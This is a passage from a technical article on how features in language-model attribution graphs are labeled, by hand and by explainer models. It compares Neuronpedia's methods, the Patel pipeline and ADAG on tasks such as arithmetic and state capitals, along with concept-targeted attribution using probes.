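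The researchers call features such as "_6 + _9" lookup-table features because they link a particular pair of inputs to a result. A label for one has to cover both the inputs and the result. Both "_6 + _9" and "sum = _5" promote numbers ending in 5, so their promoted tokens don't distinguish them, and text passages had also misled the researchers. An operand plot clearly distinguishes them, showing "_6 + _9" as separate points that repeat every ten and "sum = _5" as diagonal lines.

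Labeling a node only by its inputs isn't enough either, as the "sum = _5" node shows. The researchers also describe such features as "say a number ending in 5". If someone named this node only by the problems that activate it, as "6 + 9, 7 + 8 and similar pairs", the label would explain the edge from "_6 + _9" to the node but not the edge from the node to the answer 95.

Interventions largely confirmed that the paths are separate. Inhibiting the last-digit features of either number suppressed the whole last-digit path and left the approximate-size path mostly intact. Inhibiting the approximate-size features did the opposite. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the 6 in 36, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to itself. But suppressing the 9 in 59 produced 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92. The researchers warn against reading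 too much into the exact numbers.

Lindsey and colleagues found the same "_6 + _9" feature active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, including tables of astronomical measurements, a column of rising costs, and academic citations. One citation is to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began around 1960. Adding 36 to 1959 gives the publication year, 1995, which the model completes correctly with 98.6% probability. Suppressing the lookup feature made 1997 the most likely year. Replacing it with a "_9 + _9" feature made 1998 the most likely, matching the last digit of 9 + 9.

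A label such as "academic citations" would therefore describe many of the feature's contexts but miss what they have in common. A list of the tokens it promotes would also be incomplete. In the citation, suppressing the feature changed the answer mainly through later features and had only a weak direct effect on the output.

A feature can even promote a wrong answer while contributing to the right one. The model correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, and its graph contains a "4 + 5" lookup feature that directly promotes "9". This feature also activates features that use 9 as an input to the multiplication, so it contributes to the correct answer as well. A reader who labeled the node "say 9" might miss this and take it for a mistake that the model overcame. Other features, which are active when a sum is about to be multiplied, help activate lookup features and a feature for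 9 as an intermediate result.

### A similar comparison in GPT-2 small

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, applied the method to a smaller model, GPT-2 small, using a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features. They traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", a version of the later-year task that Dunefsky and colleagues gave the same model. For influential features, they compared the activating contexts with a heatmap of how strongly the feature promoted each possible year, given each possible starting year.

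The two kinds of evidence conflicted for some features. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" is active on the larger years in passages full of dates, including one in Roman numerals, which suggests that it compares numbers. But its heatmap barely depends on the starting year. It promotes large numbers in general, especially those above 60, and can promote 62 even when the war began in 90. One might label the feature "greater than" based on the passages, but "say a large number" based on the heatmap.

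Other features were more consistent. One contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, promoting numbers from just above 10 to about 30 and suppressing larger ones. It activated on comparisons within the same range.

Goodfire doesn't settle the reason for the disagreement, but suggests that the heatmap measures one feature in isolation, while the passages show it active alongside all the others. The heatmap would then leave out effects through later features, so neither label is reliable without an intervention. The team also handpicked the features it presents for their clarity or interest, so the examples don't show how common such disagreements are.

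### How much the case studies support the labels

Lindsey and colleagues drew their case studies from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which the method worked well. They call the sample biased and say that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The circuits show that such mechanisms exist on particular prompts, but not how often a hand-read graph would be right on a new prompt.

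Grouping features into supernodes also takes judgment. One feature in the Texas supernode is active on text about law and government in Texas. The researchers ignored the legal side because it is irrelevant to the Dallas prompt, but it could matter on another prompt. Ameisen and colleagues didn't measure whether their supernodes were coherent, and left readers to judge. They also didn't measure how much of the model's behavior the simplified diagrams explain, since these deliberately omit parts they considered necessary but uninteresting. The simplified diagram of the acronym graph omits the strongest single edge into the "say 'dag'" feature, a negative edge from a feature for words beginning with n.

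The interventions are also not fully independent of the graph. Constrained patching freezes the same attention patterns as the edge calculation and injects the same decoder vectors, so if the target feature lies within the patched range, the experiment mostly repeats the calculation. Ameisen and colleagues say that direct effects between features are "nearly forced to be confirmed", and that the real test is whether the knock-on effects follow.

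In the Dallas circuit, for example, a fall in the Texas features after inhibiting "Dallas" may be partly built into the method. The change in output from Austin to other capitals is much stronger evidence, because the original model's later layers had to produce it. Lindsey and colleagues likewise consider changes in the model's output the most important validation.

In these tests, the researchers chose the strength of each intervention by trial, usually changed several features at once, and often reported the patch range with the largest effect. In more systematic tests on 20 prompts, they removed features one at a time and compared the effects on later features with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked the effects perfectly. These patches covered only a few layers. In separate tests, the replacement model and the original responded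 fairly similarly to a change one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

Even a clear result may not settle which label is right. Inhibiting the "_6 + _9" feature spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers. That result fits both the correct label and the mistaken label "sum = _5", since under either label the last digit should become unreliable. The operand plot distinguished the two.

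The researchers made other mistakes when they labeled the addition features from text alone. They had trouble distinguishing features that differed in precision. They also couldn't always tell whether a feature responded to only a few inputs or just seemed to because those inputs were common in the dataset. They could correct these errors by testing every possible input because the task was arithmetic. They expect the problem to be worse for features involved in refusing requests, where there may be dozens of fine gradations and no way to test every input.

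## Labels written by language models from text and promoted tokens

Labeling by hand is too slow for most graphs, so researchers also have language models write the labels. A program collects evidence about a feature and passes it to an explainer model, which writes a short description. The quality of the label depends heavily on that evidence.

### Why descriptions of activating text miss "say X" features

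*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which dates from 2023 and was first used on neurons. A program runs a large body of text through the model, collects the passages where the feature is most active, and shows them to the explainer along with the feature's activation on each token.

The activations direct the explainer to the tokens where the feature is active. Those tokens usually reveal the pattern for a detection feature, but for a "say X" feature the pattern is more often in the token that comes next. For example, the "say 'dag'" feature from the acronym circuit is active on various word fragments that are followed by "dag". The explainer can see the "dag" too, but nothing marks it as important.

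When the marked tokens have little in common, the explainer tends to describe the subject of the passages or something vaguer. Golimblevskaia and colleagues give "variety of words on variety of topics" as a typical result. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that labels based on activating text also tend to miss a feature's effect on the output.

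### Neuronpedia's three lists

Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, announced a labeling method designed to catch "say X" features. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, as the site calls it, is an attempt to replicate the automatic labeling behind Anthropic's attribution graphs. It works roughly as follows:

1. Find passages in which the feature is most active, and keep about 24 tokens around the peak in each.
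2. List the token at each peak.
3. List separately the token immediately after each peak.
4. List the ten tokens whose logits the feature raises most.
5. Ask the explainer to find a pattern. If the tokens after the peaks share one, the explainer should write "say" followed by the pattern.
6. Ask for a very short answer and clean it up afterwards.

Neuronpedia ran the method on the transcoder features in the last ten layers of Gemma-2-2B and made the results the default labels for those features in its attribution graphs.

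Lin's example of a "say" feature is in layer 20. With the older method, Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled it "bracketed citation numbers within texts", and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a similar label. With the new method, Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled it "say number 8", because the token after every peak activation was an 8. Because the same model wrote both labels, the improvement came from the evidence and instructions it was given.

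Lin also notes that the feature's most promoted tokens are unrelated to the number 8. Neuronpedia's page for the feature lists "Efq", "itſelf" and "Majefty", which are spellings from old books that used a long s, and code strings such as "RenderAtEndOf".

In the other example, a layer-21 feature, the new label came from the promoted tokens. The older label was "a mix of location names, political words, and parts of code", and the new one is "cities". The ten tokens that Neuronpedia lists as most promoted are all cities, starting with Nairobi, London and Dublin.

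Both labels are more specific than the ones they replaced, but "say" is in the wrong one. Nothing in the promoted tokens supports the "say" in "Say number 8", and "cities" should have it because that label comes from the tokens the feature promotes. The error follows from the instructions, which are to use "say" when there is a pattern in the following tokens. Someone who finds a node labeled "cities" in a graph will probably take it for a detection feature.

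Two more features from layer 20 show how the evidence can conflict:

| Feature | Older label | New label | Most promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14110, layer 20 | Bracketed citation numbers | say number 8 | Old spellings and code strings |
| 5943, layer 21 | Location names, political words and code | cities | City names |
| 15676, layer 20 | Phrases about the relationship between people or things | say "one" | "another", "one", and words for "each other" in other languages |
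| 13710, layer 20 | Phrases about a physical reaction to horror | in | Old spellings |

The promoted tokens of feature 15676 include the Vietnamese "nhau" and the Dutch "elkaar", which both mean "each other". Neuronpedia labels the feature 'say "one"', presumably because its passages continue with "one another". The promoted tokens suggest a broader meaning, closer to "say each other". The older label is also useful because it describes the kind of passage where the feature is active.

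Feature 13710 shows that lists of promoted tokens can be misleading. Neuronpedia labels it "in", which has no obvious connection to the number 8, yet it shares the tokens "Efq", "Majefty" and "myſelf" in its top ten with the feature associated with the number 8. If unrelated features share these odd tokens, the tokens are of little use for labeling either one. The overlap may occur because these tokens are so rare in the training text that training did little to make their logits accurate.

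The "say 8" label could be right even though the list of promoted tokens is uninformative. The feature could raise the logit of "8" by less than it raises the logits of these rare tokens, or it could promote "8" through the five layers that follow. Comparing the feature's direct effect on "8" with its effect on the other digits would be a more useful check. The only hint on the page is that "3" is among the ten most suppressed tokens. This is weak evidence because most of the others are single letters or short fragments with nearly the same score.

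The feature is also active on 4.6% of tokens. The digit 8 is surely much rarer than that in ordinary text, so when the feature is active, the next token must usually be something else. The label describes the feature's strongest activations, but the feature may be only weakly active on the prompt someone is tracing.

Lin acknowledges that the method could miss subtle patterns spread over longer texts because it relies on lists of single tokens, though Lin had not found an example. The label also depends on which model writes it. For one early-layer autoencoder feature, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "con" and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano wrote "science/tech".

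### What a following token can show

If "8" follows every peak in a feature's activation, the activation is correlated with an 8 coming next. This doesn't show that the feature makes the model more likely to produce an 8, because the writer of the passage chose the next token, not the model.

Any feature that is active on the phrase "peanut butter and" will often have "jelly" as its following token, whatever its decoder vector does. The feature could promote "jelly", pass information about sandwiches to later features, or have no effect on the next token. Features B and C in the earlier invented example would have identical lists of following tokens, even though their effects are opposite.

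Features like C have close counterparts among real neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) identified "suppression neurons", which lower the logits of a group of related tokens, such as years. These neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the group they suppress. The paper suggests that year-suppressing neurons activate when a year is plausible but not certain, and that they work with neurons that promote years to produce a well-calibrated prediction. A labeler given only the tokens that follow would call a year-suppressing neuron "say a year", which is the opposite of its direct effect.

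Suppression neurons are fairly common. In five versions of GPT-2 medium, neurons that promote a group of tokens became more common after the middle of the model, but suppression neurons outnumbered them at the very end. Five Pythia models showed largely the same pattern. Lindsey and colleagues also often saw suppression features in the late layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Neuronpedia's "say" labels cover the last ten layers of Gemma-2-2B. If that model has suppression features too, some of these labels could name tokens that the feature suppresses, but nobody appears to have counted how many.

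It is also unsafe to infer which tokens a feature promotes from the token that activates it. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found that over 80% of neurons that detect particular tokens suppress those same tokens. These neurons tend to promote likely continuations instead. A bare label such as "cities" is therefore ambiguous, because a feature that detects city names may well make another city name less likely.

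Explainer models can infer in their written reasoning that a feature promotes a token just because that token comes next. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* is a later method that uses the same kinds of evidence with fewer instructions, and the site sometimes displays the explainer's reasoning in place of a label. In one such case, the feature is active on words in famous titles, including "Importance" in *The Importance of Being Earnest* and "Kill" in *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The explainer's output lists "of" and "a" as the words that come next, then concludes that the feature predicts the next word of the title. The promoted tokens include "of", but also "quiero" and "Sincerely". The output dismisses the tokens that don't fit and ends with the description "famous titles and their continuation".

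Another piece of displayed working shows part of the instructions. The labeling model is asked what the neuron "detects or predicts" but told not to begin its answer with "This neuron detects" or "This neuron predicts". This keeps labels short, but it removes the words that would show whether a label describes what the neuron detects or what it predicts.

Promoted tokens are better evidence of direction because they come from the decoder vector, but they cover only direct effects, and checking what activates the feature can't confirm them. Golimblevskaia and colleagues had this problem with a method that derives labels from the weights. They could test a proposed input token by running it through the model and seeing whether the feature activated. They had no such test for the promoted tokens, so they made that part of the label optional.

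Their other method, CircuitLens, comes closer to measuring the feature's actual effect. It lets the model continue a passage for 15 tokens and calculates how much the feature contributed to each one, with attention patterns and normalization frozen as in an attribution graph. One layer-21 feature is active at the word "on" and at certain verbs, but its main effect is to help produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". In one passage it is active near "is proposed", and the model continues with a new sentence, "The mechanism is based on", a connection that a list of immediately following tokens would miss.

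Most features have most of their influence on the first generated token, which gives some support to Neuronpedia's focus on the next token. Features in early layers rarely contribute directly to the output. CircuitLens also takes a lot of compute, since each generated token needs a forward and a backward pass through the model.

### A stricter test for "say"

Patel and colleagues designed their labeling instructions to limit the use of "say". OpenAI's GPT-5 mini receives the prompt being traced, five passages that activate the feature, and the tokens the feature most promotes and suppresses. Under the instructions, the passages are the main evidence, and the promoted tokens count only when they show a clear and consistent pattern.

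GPT-5 mini then decides which of three types fits best:

- An input feature is active on a particular token or category of tokens, and its label names what activates it.
- An output feature consistently promotes a particular next token or category, and its label takes the form "say X".
- An abstract or middle feature fits neither description, and its label describes the kind of text or situation in which it is active.

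GPT-5 mini chooses between "X" and "say X" based on the words where the feature is active. If they are content words, the label should normally name the concept. If they are structural words that lead up to something, such as prepositions, articles or punctuation, the label can be "say X", as long as X consistently follows. The instructions favor the plain concept in unclear cases because "say X" is "a stronger claim".

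This reduces the risk of labeling a feature "say X" just because X happens to follow. But the test still relies mostly on text, and a feature that is active on prepositions before city names could suppress those names rather than promote them. Because the test is strict, it will also give some real output features concept labels.

In the sample labels for the Dallas prompt, one feature is labeled "say capital city". It is active on words like "in" and "from" before place names and promotes "Washington", "Beijing" and "Canberra". Another is active on the names of states, which are content words, but GPT-5 mini labeled it 'say "governor"' because its top promoted tokens are all forms of "govern" or "governor". It was right to give the promoted tokens more weight than the test based on word type. A third feature is active on city names and in lists of cities and consistently promotes city names,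 and its label is "City / city-list", without "say".

After labeling the features, GPT-5 mini groups them into supernodes in three passes. It first forms groups from the 50 most influential features, then assigns the rest in batches of 50, and finally merges, renames or drops groups. Throughout, features that promote a concept must stay separate from features that represent it, and features that suppress it form a third kind of group. This rule would keep "say Austin" out of the Texas supernode in the Dallas circuit. One misplaced feature is enough reason to split a group.

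The rule against mixing depends on accurate labels. GPT-5 mini groups features using their written descriptions, without the passages or promoted tokens behind them. If the first step labels an output feature "Austin" instead of "say Austin", the later steps have little basis for correcting it, and the rule then keeps the feature out of the group where it belongs. The pipeline also doesn't use each feature's layer, token position or connections, whereas Lindsey and colleagues relied on a feature's role in the graph to judge whether it was an output feature.

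Another instruction forbids groups such as "say 'is'", on the grounds that function words are rarely meaningful. Taken literally, this would remove the last step from several of the graphs that Patel and colleagues used to test the pipeline, such as the one for "The keys on the cabinet", which the model continues with "are". However, the instructions allow some exceptions where grammar is central to a prompt.

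### How the automatic groups compare with human ones

Patel and colleagues compared their supernodes with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated for the software of Hanna and colleagues. They scored each supernode on feature detection and text detection. In both tests, a language model reads a description of the supernode. For feature detection, it then picks which one of ten feature descriptions belongs to the supernode. For text detection, it picks which five of ten passages activate the supernode's members.

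| Supernodes | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Chance | 10% | 50% |

The version that uses only the top 50 features is one of the fairest comparisons, because its groups are close in size to the human groups. It scores 14 points higher on feature detection and almost exactly the same on text detection.

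The feature detection result probably overstates the pipeline's advantage. GPT-5 mini formed the automatic groups by reading the feature descriptions, and the test measures whether a language model can match those same descriptions to the group. People could group features using what they saw in the passages, the promoted tokens or the graph, but this information helps in the test only if it also appears in the descriptions. Patel and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges and found a similar gap. This rules out the explanation that GPT-5 mini simply scored its own groups higher, but the new judges still used the same descriptions.

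The comparison also doesn't test human labels, because a language model wrote a new description of every supernode, including those people made, from the descriptions of its members. The scores therefore compare how people and the pipeline grouped features, and don't show whether "say basketball" was a better name than "basketball".

A second experiment used 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about U.S. states and half about other countries. The pipeline produced a supernode for the intermediate state or country on 97 of them. On two of the others, the graph contained a relevant feature but the pipeline didn't group it, and on the last, the pruned graph contained no such feature.

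This is a good result for finding hidden steps, but it is less informative about "say" labels. Patel and colleagues counted a match whenever the supernode's label contained the state or country name, so "Texas" and "say Texas" would both count, although they imply different roles in the circuit.

The researchers then intervened on the intermediate supernodes. Setting their activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct capital, and doubling them raised it, whether or not the model had originally answered correctly. The supernodes therefore affect the answer, but distinguishing "Texas" from "say Texas" would also require measuring the probability of "Texas" itself, not just that of the capital.

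### Why high scores can accompany poor labels

Tests on arithmetic prompts revealed a problem that the scores had not shown. Patel and colleagues ran the pipeline on about 200 addition prompts to see whether it would reveal the parallel paths that Lindsey and colleagues had found. It produced 1,885 supernodes, and a language model judged that only 12 of them were named after an arithmetic mechanism. About 65% were named after surface tokens, such as particular digits or the plus sign, and another 29% were general "say a number" groups.

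About 94% of the names described only an input or only an output, but the label of a lookup-table feature has to cover both. The three-type scheme may contribute to the problem because the explainer has to choose between input and output. Patel and colleagues call the labels too coarse and think that better description and grouping steps could still recover the mechanism.

These supernodes still scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection in a sample of 20 graphs. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure.

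The same limitation applies to the standard scores for single features. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, describes two of them. In detection scoring, a language model reads a feature's label and decides which of several passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, certain tokens in each passage are marked, and the model decides which passages are marked correctly.

Suppose a feature is active just before "jelly" and lowers the logit of "jelly", but is labeled "say jelly". A judge given that label would correctly choose passages in which "jelly" comes next, so the label would score high even though it has the direction of the effect backwards. If the explainer corrected the label to "suppress jelly", the score might not change.

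Patel and colleagues also use a test that includes output evidence. A judge sees a feature's passages and promoted tokens and picks its description from ten candidates. The judge chose correctly 79.9% of the time. This test could expose some bad labels, but the nine wrong candidates describe other features, so "say jelly" could easily be the best match even if "jelly" is missing from the promoted tokens. A better test would offer the judge "jelly", "say jelly" and "suppress jelly" for the same feature.

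Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, provide more general evidence that scores based on activating text can be high even when a model's weights are random. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model labeled 100 features from each autoencoder, and they scored the labels by fuzzing. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the random copies scored about as well as the trained models. In a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared, scores fell to about chance.

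The random models are useless at predicting text, so "say X" is meaningless as a label for their features. Their features could still get good labels because many were active on only one or a few tokens, which are easy to describe. A high score in a trained model therefore shows that the label predicts when the feature is active, but not whether it describes the feature's effect on the output.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues used a score that measures how strongly changing a feature's activation moves the model's output in the direction the label implies. Scores were low for every labeling method they compared, including those that used promoted tokens, although the scores rose in later layers. They suspect that other parts of the model compensate for changes to a single transcoder feature, and suggest intervening on groups of features or whole circuits instead.

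## Labels from gradients on the traced prompt

Neuronpedia's lists of passages and promoted tokens don't depend on the traced prompt. *ADAG*, by researchers at Stanford University and the nonprofit AI lab Transluce, instead uses gradients on the traced prompts, which measure how much one number in the model changes when another changes slightly. The researchers use these gradients to calculate which words in the prompt made a feature active and which candidate answers the feature made more or less likely.

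### A capital-city circuit made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, an earlier paper by the same team, traced circuits in the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The team froze attention patterns, normalization and the nonlinear function inside each MLP layer, much as Ameisen and colleagues do. Where the model multiplies two signals, they halved the gradient so that the contributions at each layer still add up to the logit. They also measured neurons' activations instead of the MLP layer's output, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

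On the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", this method found 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups that Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, though the researchers knew of that result when they chose the 23 neurons.

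The neuron descriptions came from an automatic method that tries to predict when a neuron is active. It describes one neuron in the "say Austin" group as 'words ending in "un"' and the most influential neuron in the "say a capital" group as responding to "is" in sentences about state capitals. Neither description includes what the neuron promotes, so the researchers had to infer the "say" in both group names.

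They tested this by changing the neurons' activations. On most of their 50 capital-city questions, adjusting the "is" neuron alone could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This supports the "say a capital" label, which the neuron's description would not have suggested. On the Dallas question, changing any one of the six groups except "state" altered the top answer.

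### An attribution profile for each feature

*ADAG* automates the labeling and grouping. For each feature on each prompt, it calculates an attribution profile made up of two lists of numbers.

The input attribution has one number for each token in the prompt:

input attribution of token i = x(i) · ∂a/∂x(i)

Here x(i) is the vector for token i as it enters the model, a is the feature's activation, and ∂a/∂x(i) is the gradient of the activation with respect to that vector.

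The output contribution has one number for each candidate next token:

output contribution to token j = a × ∂(logit of j)/∂a

The candidates are the model's five likeliest next tokens. On the Dallas question they include "Austin" and "Texas".

Suppose a feature on the word "and" in "For lunch I had peanut butter and" has an activation of 4. Its input attribution might be 2.5 from "peanut", 1 from "butter" and 0.5 from "and". Its output contribution might be +3 to "jelly" and −0.5 to "honey". The two lists together support a label such as "peanut butter, say jelly".

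The output contribution differs from the direct logit effect because the gradient follows every path to the output, including paths through later features. In the earlier invented example, feature A has no direct effect on the token's logit, but its output contribution is +1. Because the profile includes these indirect effects, it is useful for early and middle features, whose lists of promoted tokens often mean little.

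However, a positive contribution to a token isn't enough to justify a "say" label. A feature that detects Texas and activates "say Austin" features will also contribute positively to "Austin". The graph's edges could help to separate the two cases, because they're calculated from gradients that don't pass through intermediate MLP layers, but *ADAG* writes its descriptions from the profiles alone.

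### Locality bias

The researchers argue that activating contexts and direct logit effects share a "locality bias", because both describe a feature by what happens at the token where it is active. The contexts highlight that token, and the direct logit effects cover only the feature's influence on the next token. But attention can bring in information from much earlier in the text and carry a feature's effect to a much later position.

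To measure the bias on the input side, they chose 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found the 20 passages that activated each neuron most, then calculated how much of the activation came from the eight preceding tokens. These tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers, and less well in later ones.

On the output side, they looked for the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the logit of the actual next token. In the first layer, this neuron was more than half of the time on an earlier token than the one making the prediction. In later layers, it was closer to the token making the prediction.

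The two biases therefore make a highlighted token least informative about late features, which include most "say X" features, and a list of promoted tokens least informative about early features.

These measurements exclude the beginning-of-text token, which received most of the input attribution in later layers, possibly because attention heads often attend to it when they have little information to move. Activating contexts also usually show more than eight tokens, so the important earlier word may well be visible to the explainer, but nothing marks it as important.

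### Grouping features by their inputs and outputs

*ADAG* puts two features in the same supernode only if both their inputs and their outputs are similar. For each prompt on which both features appear, it calculates the cosine similarity p between their input attributions and the cosine similarity q between their output contributions. It replaces negative values with zero and takes the harmonic mean:

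similarity = 2pq / (p + q)

If either value is zero, the score is also zero. The method averages the score over the prompts and then sorts the features into a number of groups that the researchers choose.

An ordinary mean would let a high similarity on one side make up for a low or negative one on the other, as these invented pairs show:

| Pair of features | Input similarity | Output similarity | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
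|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same inputs, mostly opposite effects | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Similar inputs, barely related effects | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Similar inputs and effects | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Features B and C from the earlier example have identical inputs and opposite effects, so their score is zero. The rule also separates features that promote the same word in response to different inputs.

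*ADAG* tested its method on the capital-city questions by counting pairs within each group that had opposite effects on every candidate token. With 16 groups, 0.1% of pairs were opposed in this way, compared with 14.4%, 14.6% and 20.2% for three simpler methods that joined the two lists into one before clustering. With 64 groups, the figures were 0.0% for *ADAG*'s method and 10.3% to 22.5% for the simpler ones.

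The harmonic mean accounts for only part of this improvement. Replacing it with an ordinary mean while keeping the rest of the method still gave only 0.2% or 1.3% at 16 groups, depending on the treatment of negative values. Keeping the harmonic mean but omitting a normalization step in the clustering raised the figure at 64 groups to 11.7%. The count is also strict, since it excludes a pair that disagrees on four of the five candidates.

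The groups are not especially well separated either. On a standard measure of separation, where 1 is best and 0 means the groups overlap, *ADAG* scored 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64.

### How well the descriptions predict the profiles

*ADAG* describes the input and output sides of each group separately. For the input side, a specially trained version of Llama reads the prompts with the most important tokens marked. For the output side, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the prompts along with a score from −10 to 10 for each candidate token. These scores give Haiku evidence about words the model might have produced, which ordinary passages don't provide.

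To score a description, another model call uses it to predict the numbers in the profile. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual numbers, so 1 is perfect. The researchers compared the models' descriptions with those of one human expert on eight hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit:

| Group | Input side, human | Input side, model | Output side, human | Output side, model |
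|---|---|---|---|---|
| "say a capital" | 0.853 | 0.797 | 0.518 | 0.727 |
| "say Austin" | 0.665 | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| "Texas" | 0.925 | 0.871 | 0.951 | 0.997 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The models did about as well as the human on the input side and much better on the output side. But the researchers kept the best of 20 model descriptions for each group, chosen by the same score they report. The human also had to write descriptions for a model to guess numbers from, which is a different task from explaining a feature to a person.

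The two "say" groups show that a high average can hide weak labels. The model's input description for "say Austin" scored 0.437, well below the human's. The model's and the human's output descriptions both scored 0.598, even though "promotes Austin" seems like an easy description to write. The "Texas" group scored much higher on the output side, at 0.997, so a good output description doesn't mean that a group deserves a "say" label.

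Claude Opus 4.6 then condenses the two descriptions into a short label. Suppressing groups get labels such as "not[southern capitals]", which make the direction of their effect clear. Other labels don't show whether they describe a group's input or its output. One group responds to the word "capital" and promotes the names of state capitals, but its label is "capital city first token". Another group is labeled "Los Angeles California" in one of the paper's lists and "state tokens" in another. The second label is closer to the group's output description, which is that it promotes state names.

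### Removing groups on the Dallas question

The researchers ran the whole method on the capital-city questions with 64 groups, then set the activations of one group at a time to zero. Llama normally answers the Dallas question with "Austin", at 96.5%. Most groups made little difference, but a few had clear effects:

| Group removed | Result |
|---|---|
| "capital city first token" | "Texas" became the top answer, at 93.4% |
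| "Dallas Texas" | "Austin" fell to 52.7%, while "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8% |
| "capital city initiation" | "Austin" fell to 87.9% and "Texas" rose to 9.3% |
| "not[southern capitals]" | "Austin" rose to 98.4% |

The change from "Austin" to "Texas" is good evidence that the first group helps the model go from a state to its capital. Removing the same group on the Sacramento question made "California" the top answer, at 87.1%.

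The evidence for "not[southern capitals]" is weaker. The probability of "Austin" could rise only slightly, and the label fails on a similar question whose answer is Atlanta. Several removals that barely affected the Atlanta question left "Atlanta" at about 34% and "Georgia" at about 63%, so these are probably close to the model's normal probabilities. If the label were right, removing "not[southern capitals]" should have raised "Atlanta". Instead, "Atlanta" fell to 26.6% and "Georgia" rose to 72.3%. This may be because the group suppresses the names of states as well as capitals, as its longer description states.

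The automatic groups also lack a step that the hand-made ones include. "Dallas" and "Texas" share one group, and no group has a label like "say Austin". The method may have merged the features for Dallas, Texas and "say Austin" because their profiles are similar. They can all trace back to the word "Dallas" and contribute to the answer "Austin". Many features also appear on only one of the questions, which leaves little other evidence for separating them. Several of the automatic groups are named after a single city or state.

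Qwen3 32B, a larger model, gave similar results. One group was labeled "Austin Dallas capital", which combines the city in the question with the answer. Another was labeled "Sacramento S-capitals", but removing it reduced "Austin" to 1.0%, so its effect was much broader than its label suggests.

*ADAG* found arithmetic patterns better than the pipeline of Patel and colleagues, which named few groups after an arithmetic mechanism. Across 10,000 addition problems, it found one group that was active when the sum was near 40 or 140 and another that was active when the sum was even. But on 18 + 24, neither removing nor doubling any single group changed the top answer from 42. The researchers also applied *ADAG* to harmful medical advice and found groups whose activations they could change to make such advice more or less common.

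### Tracing a concept instead of a token

An attribution graph normally ends in the logits of the most likely next tokens, so pruning removes features that have little influence on those logits. Some of the pruned features may be important for recognizing what the text is about. For example, a model reading an insult quoted in a harassment report might continue with "removed", and the graph for that word might not show how the model recognized the insult.

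Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, address this with concept-targeted attribution. They first train a linear probe, which looks for a direction in the residual stream that distinguishes, say, toxic text from harmless text. The probe's score is the dot product of that direction, θ, with the residual stream, x:

S = θ · x

They then build the graph as usual, but with the probe's score as the target in place of a logit. Pruning keeps the features that most influence this score, so a feature can stay in the graph because it helps the model represent the concept, even if it has little effect on the next word.

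They compared the two kinds of graph for four concepts in Gemma-2-2B. The approximate numbers of features were:

| Concept | Only in the concept graph | Only in the token graph | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 190 | 347 | 166 |
| Sentiment | 203 | 394 | 174 |
| Reasoning | 130 | 539 | 195 |
| Truthfulness | 168 | 297 | 190 |

Between 40% and 54% of the features in each concept graph were therefore missing from the matching token graph, so someone who labeled only the token graph would not see them.

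Removing the features found only in the toxicity graph lowered the average toxicity score from 103 to 41 and never changed the model's top next token. Removing those found only in the token graph changed the top token every time but barely affected the toxicity score. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the features found only in the truthfulness graph changed the top token on 25% of prompts, and the features in both graphs had the largest effect on the score.

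These results show that the two targets select features with different roles, but the separation may result partly from the method. A feature in a layer after the one where the probe reads can't affect the probe's score, however important it is to the next token. The researchers also compared each removal only with the unchanged model, and not with removing the same number of random features. In Llama-3.2-1B, the pattern was similar for toxicity, but the truthfulness probe was right only 55% of the time, so there was little to trace.

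A concept graph can also lead to one-sided labels. One feature in the truthfulness graphs is active on the names of cities, countries and regions, but Palit and colleagues describe it as a falsehood detector. They suggest that it responds to geographic mismatches, since some of the false statements name the wrong capital. But true statements about capitals contain place names too. The label "falsehood" therefore describes the feature's relationship to the probe rather than what activates it. Similarly, a feature that appears in many reasoning graphs is active on phrases such as "formal or casual", so it seems to detect a type of question rather than reasoning.

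### A better list of promoted words for middle layers

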